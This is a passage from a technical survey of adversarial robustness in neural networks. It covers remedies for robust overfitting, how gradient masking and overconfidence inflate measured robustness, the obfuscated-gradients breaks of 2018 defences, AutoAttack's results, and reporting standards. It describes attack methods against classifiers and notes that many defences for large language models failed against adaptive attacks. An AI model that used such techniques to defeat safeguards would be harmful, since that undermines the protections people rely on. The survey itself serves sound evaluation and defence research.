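The last three methods almost remove the decline, but they improve on the best PGD checkpoint by less than three points and leave most of the gap between training and test accuracy. The experiment combines distillation with weight averaging, so it doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. In Xiao and colleagues' convex analysis, averaging halves the bound on the gap and leaves the bound on the optimisation error unchanged.

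Another approach builds on the Moreau envelope, the smoothed version of Φ from the section on convergence theorems. In *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) keep a second copy of the weights as an anchor. They repeatedly train the network with a penalty on its distance from the anchor, then move the anchor part of the way towards the network. This removes the ε term from the stability bound and leaves only a term that shrinks as n grows. They conclude that the gap has two separate parts: a decline in robustness that a better algorithm can prevent, and a limit on robustness that only more data can raise.

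Adversarial weight perturbation, which *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists among the remedies, targets sharp minima. Before each update, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the robust loss, then uses the gradient computed there. For the loss aθ²/2, perturbing the weight by up to 0.1 gives a worst-case loss of 0.005a at the minimum, so training now favours small values of a. The aim becomes to find a neighbourhood in which Φ is low throughout, rather than a point where ∇Φ is zero.

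Extra data raises the ceiling, and the data need not have labels. An attack can succeed only if the model is already wrong or if some perturbation changes its prediction, so

robust error ≤ clean error + share of inputs whose prediction an attacker can change.

The last term involves no labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019), Zhai, Cai and colleagues use a similar decomposition to show that, with enough unlabelled data, robust learning can need almost as few labels as ordinary learning. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, and the best robust error fell from 46.7% to 40.2%. This was the only method they tried that clearly improved on early stopping alone. It still needed early stopping, because the error fluctuated widely late in training and averaged 47.1% over the last five epochs. Images from generative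 models can also be used, but Wei and colleagues note that this takes much more data and computation.

Nobody has fully solved robust overfitting. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls it a central failure of adversarial training and describes early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies. *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that bounds on the robust generalisation gap unavoidably depend on the input dimension unless the data have additional structure.

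## How measured robustness depends on the attack

A small input gradient means that a tiny change to the image barely changes the loss. It therefore seems to be better evidence of robustness than a small parameter gradient, and for small perturbation budgets it is often good evidence. But the input gradient describes the loss only close to the original image, so a network can have a tiny one without being any more robust. Attacks that follow the gradient may then fail, which makes the measured robust accuracy too high.

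### What the input gradient predicts

Within an ℓ∞ budget of ε, changing the i-th of an image's d values can add at most about ε|gᵢ| to the loss, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The largest predicted rise is the sum of these terms, ε‖g‖₁, and FGSM uses the perturbation that gives it. Within a Euclidean budget of ε, the best perturbation points along g, and the predicted rise is ε‖g‖₂.

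This estimate ignores curvature. Suppose the second derivative of the loss is at most K in every direction throughout the box. No perturbation in the box is longer than ε√d, so

rise in the loss ≤ ε‖g‖₁ + ½Kdε².

For a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255, the second term is about 1.5K. Even if g is zero, K = 1 allows the loss to rise by 1.5, easily enough to flip a confident prediction between two classes. At ε = 1/255, the same K allows a rise of only 0.02. A gradient that predicts the effect of small attacks well can therefore be useless for larger ones. For a ReLU network with upward kinks, no finite K exists.

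For example, suppose a two-class model's score for the correct label is 2 − 4t², where t is the fraction of the budget that the attacker uses in some direction. At t = 0 the slope is zero, so the estimated rise in loss is zero. At t = 1 the score is −2, so the model misclassifies the image, and the logistic loss has risen from 0.13 to 2.13. An attack that starts exactly at the image never moves in this direction, but an attack from a random starting point usually does.

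The estimate also suggests a way to train. Averaging the loss on a clean image and on its FGSM version gives, to first order,

½[ℓ + (ℓ + ε‖g‖₁)] = ℓ + (ε/2)‖g‖₁.

Training on both versions should therefore have nearly the same effect as penalising the input gradient. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) tested this on CIFAR-10 by training small convolutional networks with gradient penalties, one-step attacks or seven-step PGD, each at several strengths. All these methods gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability, defined as the share of images whose prediction an attack can change. A network's average gradient norm closely predicted its vulnerability, whichever method was used to train it.

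However, their attacker could change each pixel value by only 0.5% of its range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255. The curvature term is about 39 times smaller at that budget than at 8/255, so the experiment doesn't show that a gradient penalty would match PGD training at the usual budget. Curvature mattered even in another experiment with a budget of 0.08%. The input gradients at the original images were on average half as large as those around them, so the loss rose about twice as much as the estimate predicted. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that this may be why multi-step training works better than single-step training.

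They also found that after about 50 epochs, the average norm of the input gradient kept falling on the training images but rose on the test images. A network trained without strong regularisation can therefore look less and less vulnerable to attack on its training set while becoming more vulnerable on new images. The gap between training and test norms was wider for larger images, even though they had made these by copying the pixels of CIFAR-10 photographs, which adds no information. On test images, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grew roughly in proportion to √d, or eightfold when the side of the image went from 32 to 256 pixels.

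### Hiding the gradient by raising confidence

The simplest form of gradient masking needs only one multiplication. Suppose there are two classes, and let m be the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one. The cross-entropy is ln(1 + exp(−m)). If we multiply both scores by a positive number c, no prediction changes on any image, clean or attacked, but the input gradient becomes

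−[c / (1 + exp(cm))] · ∇ₓm.

The factor in brackets behaves as follows on a correctly classified image:

| Multiplier c | Factor at m = 2 | Factor at m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.00000002 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 10⁻⁸⁵ | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | Below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ | 4 × 10⁻⁴¹ |

The input gradient grows at first for images close to the decision boundary, but it eventually vanishes for every correctly classified image. Anyone who used it to measure robustness would conclude that the network had become almost perfectly robust.

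FGSM and PGD use only the signs of the gradient's components, so in exact arithmetic a tiny gradient would work as well as a large one. But computers round sufficiently small numbers to zero, which erases their signs. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 defence whose computed gradient was exactly zero in almost every component. Its accuracy was 81.30% on clean images and 79.67% under a strong version of PGD with cross-entropy, but other attacks reduced it to 40.22%. Dividing the class scores by a constant before running PGD gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness. This rescaling is valid because an image that fools the rescaled network also fools the original.

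A better measure compares the gradient of m with m itself. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues quote a bound that Hein and Andriushchenko proved in 2017. For two classes and an ℓ∞ attacker, it implies that if the ℓ1 norm of ∇ₓm is at most G throughout the box, no perturbation in the box smaller than m/G can change the prediction. If m = 2 and G = 50, m/G is 0.04, which is more than 8/255 (about 0.031), so no perturbation in the box can change the prediction. Multiplying the scores by c multiplies both m and G by c, so m/G stays the same. But G must bound the norm throughout the box, and finding such a bound for a deep network is as hard as computing other certificates.

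Overconfidence can also weaken attacks that never compute a gradient. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* tested text classifiers, including one that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. TextFooler, an attack that replaces words and tracks how the predicted probabilities change, cut the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 88.96% to 17.82%. Multiplying the scores to make the classifier extremely confident raised its accuracy under the same attack to 54.35%. Its accuracy fell back to 17.82% when the attacker first rescaled the scores to give realistic probabilities.

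A training method can accidentally make a network overconfident, which makes it look more robust than it is. Latorre and colleagues' method, Danskin's Descent Direction, appeared to raise accuracy under the TextFooler attack to 56.54%, but rescaling the scores brought it down to 18.36%. The researchers traced the overconfidence to a step that normalises the gradient during training. This doesn't overturn the method's CIFAR-10 results, which came from other networks and attacks, but it is a good reason to check them in the same way. Dividing the scores by 200 during training, which forced the network to learn larger differences between them, did improve accuracy after rescaling, from 18.79% to 26.83%.

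### Defences that failed in 2018

Gradient masking was once very common among published defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to resist attackers who know the network's weights, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. Athalye and his co-authors broke six of these completely and one partially, using a different technique for each cause:

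- Some defences pass the image through a step with no useful derivative. Rounding each pixel value to a few levels is a simple example, because its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The attack applies the step as usual when it computes the prediction, but pretends when it computes the gradient that the step leaves the image unchanged.
- Some defences alter the image or the network at random, so a single gradient is unreliable. The attack averages the gradient over many random draws.
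- Some defences clean the image through a long series of computations, which makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attack searches over a different set of variables, chosen so that it doesn't have to differentiate through the whole series.

Excluding any adversarial training the papers added, the six broken defences ended with accuracies between 0% and 9%, and the seventh with 55%. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the attacks did not invalidate its original claims.

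Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masking:

1. A one-step attack does better than a multi-step attack.
2. An attack that sees only the network's outputs does better than one that uses its gradients.
3. An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't always succeed.
4. Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
5. A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

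Each sign shows that some attack is weaker than it should be. In the last case, for example, an attacker with a larger budget could always reuse the perturbation found with the smaller one.

In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that the five signs do not cover every kind of masking, so researchers were wrong to start treating the absence of all five as proof that a defence was sound. Athalye and colleagues had themselves given a similar warning. A defence that shows one of the signs can also still be useful. Croce and Hein found that an attack without gradients beat the gradient attacks on eight of the nine MNIST networks they tested, including one from Mądry and colleagues that kept 88.50% accuracy.

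### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that test results would not depend on how carefully each researcher had tuned an attack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if the network classifies the original correctly and none of the attacks causes a misclassification.

The first attack is APGD with cross-entropy. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, which may be too large to settle on a maximum or too small to explore the box. APGD starts with steps of 2ε. At set points, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss or if the highest loss has stopped rising. After halving, it continues from the best perturbation so far.

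The second attack is APGD with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. In its basic form, this loss is

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score),

where z_y is the score of the correct class. For scores of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, DLR is −2/4 = −0.5, and it is still −0.5 if we multiply all the scores by 1,000. It is positive only when the prediction is wrong. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that tries up to nine wrong classes one at a time, much as BETA does.

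FAB, the third attack, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and succeeds if that perturbation fits within the budget. At each step it approximates the decision boundary with a flat surface. It uses gradients of the scores, not of the loss, so a saturated cross-entropy doesn't affect it. Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that improve its objective, and stops after 5,000 queries.

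Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For all but one, it measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The table gives percentage accuracies for seven CIFAR-10 models at a budget of about 8/255. The first four are from papers by Wang and Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, Pang and colleagues, and Chan and colleagues. The other three were trained with ordinary PGD, TRADES, and PGD with early stopping.

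| Model | Clean | Original paper | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang, 2019 | 92.82 | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2020 | 79.28 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Pang and colleagues, 2020 | 93.52 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Chan and colleagues, 2020 | 93.79 | 15.5 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
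| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 56.43 | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 59.43 | 53.08 |
| Rice and colleagues | 85.34 | 58 | 57.00 | 53.43 | 53.83 | 61.37 | 53.42 |

At least one attack fails on each of the first four models, but not the same one each time. On the model of Pang and colleagues, APGD with cross-entropy barely works, while APGD with DLR fools the network on every image, as one would expect if the cross-entropy gradient had vanished. On the model of Xiao and colleagues, FAB never succeeds and Square Attack beats every other attack, which suggests that the gradients themselves are misleading. Square Attack does badly on the model of Chan and colleagues, where gradient-based attacks work well.

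Across all 49 models, the targeted DLR attack was the most reliable of the four, never falling more than 12 percentage points behind the best attack. At worst, APGD with cross-entropy fell 89 points behind, Square Attack 70 and FAB 59. Combining the attacks also helps when none of them fails badly, because they fool the network on different images. On Wang and Zhang's model, accuracy is 29.10% under the best single attack and 26.93% under all four together.

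The three adversarially trained models lost only 3 to 5 points. A better attack therefore changed the ranking of the defences as well as their scores. Wang and Zhang's model had appeared 20 points more robust than that of Mądry and colleagues, but under AutoAttack it was 17 points less robust. The apparent lead of early-stopped PGD over TRADES shrank from 1.6 points to 0.3. Multi-step adversarial training probably holds up because it leaves little room for masking. A network that masks adversarial examples from one kind of step can still be fooled by PGD, as FGSM-trained networks are after catastrophic overfitting.

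### How robust are the best models now?

Strong attacks now give nearly the same accuracy on the leading adversarially trained models. On the nine CIFAR-10 models that Robey and colleagues used to test BETA, accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 63.35% to 70.69%. Accuracy under thirty steps of targeted APGD differed from each model's AutoAttack accuracy by 0.01 to 0.15 points, or at most 15 images in a test set of 10,000.

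The attacks that agree so well all target one wrong class at a time. Untargeted attacks can still overestimate robustness by several points, even on models with no obvious masking. Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested several versions of APGD at a budget of 8/255 in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, presented in April 2026. Their hybrid attack starts with cross-entropy, briefly uses a targeted loss to find a better starting direction, and then switches to DLR. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

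| Data set | Clean | Cross-entropy | DLR | Hybrid | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.26 | 73.48 | 71.61 | 70.74 | 70.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22 | 48.12 | 43.92 | 42.88 | 42.70 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 65.19 | 37.43 | 32.52 | 31.40 | 31.28 |

The cross-entropy attack overestimates robust accuracy by 2.8 points with ten classes, 5.4 with 100 and 6.2 with the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. This trend fits the earlier point that an attacker can raise cross-entropy by spreading probability over many wrong classes without making any of them the top prediction, though the data sets also differ in other ways. The hybrid attack nearly matches the targeted one and takes about a seventh of the time on the CIFAR-10 network.

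The best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison reaches 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, up from 59.53% for the best model in Croce and Hein's evaluation six years earlier. Most of that improvement is probably real, because both figures come from the same set of attacks and newer attacks have lowered the results for leading models only slightly. An attacker who changes each pixel value by at most 8/255 can still make the best model misclassify about a quarter of the test images.

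Many of these figures come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack. It restricts entry to keep out defences that only make gradient attacks ineffective. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known accuracy, which takes other attacks into account. The second figure can be lower because AutoAttack doesn't always find the worst perturbation.

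### What AutoAttack can miss

A successful attack proves that an image is not robust, but an image that survives one attack may still be vulnerable to another. Robust accuracy measured with a fixed set of attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and adding attacks can only lower it.

AutoAttack limits each run of its gradient attacks to 100 iterations, which can be too few. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* reports runs of APGD and FAB for up to 500 iterations on 88 CIFAR-10 images, in which the attacks often found their best perturbation only after the first 100. The paper also introduces a slower attack that checks whether its search has nearly reached a stationary point and stayed within the perturbation budget. These checks show when an attack stopped too early, but a stationary point may be only a local maximum.

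Combining attacks lowers the measured accuracy further. On a robust CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 0.03, APGD left 69.44% accuracy with cross-entropy and 67.71% with a loss based on score differences. Counting an image as misclassified if either version succeeded lowered accuracy to 67.33%, and adding the slower attack lowered it to 67.26%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet with a budget of 0.016, about 4/255, the two versions of APGD left 46.78% and 47.54%. Together they left 45.20%, and adding the slower attack lowered this to 45.12%.

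In a few cases, a certificate limits how much further a stronger attack could lower the measured robust accuracy. One MNIST network in Croce and Hein's evaluation was proven to have robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Its original paper reported 96.38%, and AutoAttack reduced this to 93.96%, so the true value is at most 0.64 points lower. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certificates are much too loose to give such a narrow range.

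The more serious danger is a defence that makes all four attacks fail together. An adaptive attack avoids this because it is designed around how the defence works. The techniques of Athalye and colleagues are adaptive, and so is rescaling the scores of an overconfident network. Croce and Hein had to adapt AutoAttack to test defences with random components. In three of nine tests, they averaged 20 gradients at each step and left out FAB. FAB returns points so close to the decision boundary that a slight random change can undo the attack. In seven of the nine tests, accuracy was more than 10 points lower than the original paper reported, and for one defence it fell from 47.6% to 9.9%.

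Defenders can also tune against a fixed test, deliberately or not. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum requirement for new defences, and RobustBench invites results from adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack seems to overestimate robustness. In recent evaluations, many defences for large language models that had resisted weak or fixed attacks likewise failed once the attacker adapted to them.

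### What to report beside a convergence curve

A curve of the parameter-gradient norm needs some labels of its own: which attack supplied the perturbations, whether the gradient is an average over the whole training set or over a batch, and how large the weights are. To support a claim of robustness, an evaluation should also report:

- Clean and robust accuracy on new images, with the norm and the budget, for the checkpoint that people will actually use. Because of robust overfitting, this may not be the checkpoint with the lowest training loss.
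- The result of each attack in AutoAttack as well as the combined result. A model on which one attack leaves 89% and another leaves 0% needs a closer look, even if the combined figure is correct.
- The result of at least one attack designed for this defence, with an account of what the researchers tried. If the network is very confident, they should also attack it with rescaled scores.
- Robust accuracy as the number of attack steps and random restarts grows. If it is still falling at the largest number tested, the attack has not finished.
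- Robust accuracy as the budget grows. At a budget of 0.5, where every image can become the same grey, robust accuracy on ten balanced classes cannot exceed 10%. If the attack leaves more than that, the attack is failing.
- Certified accuracy at the same budget, if anyone can compute it.
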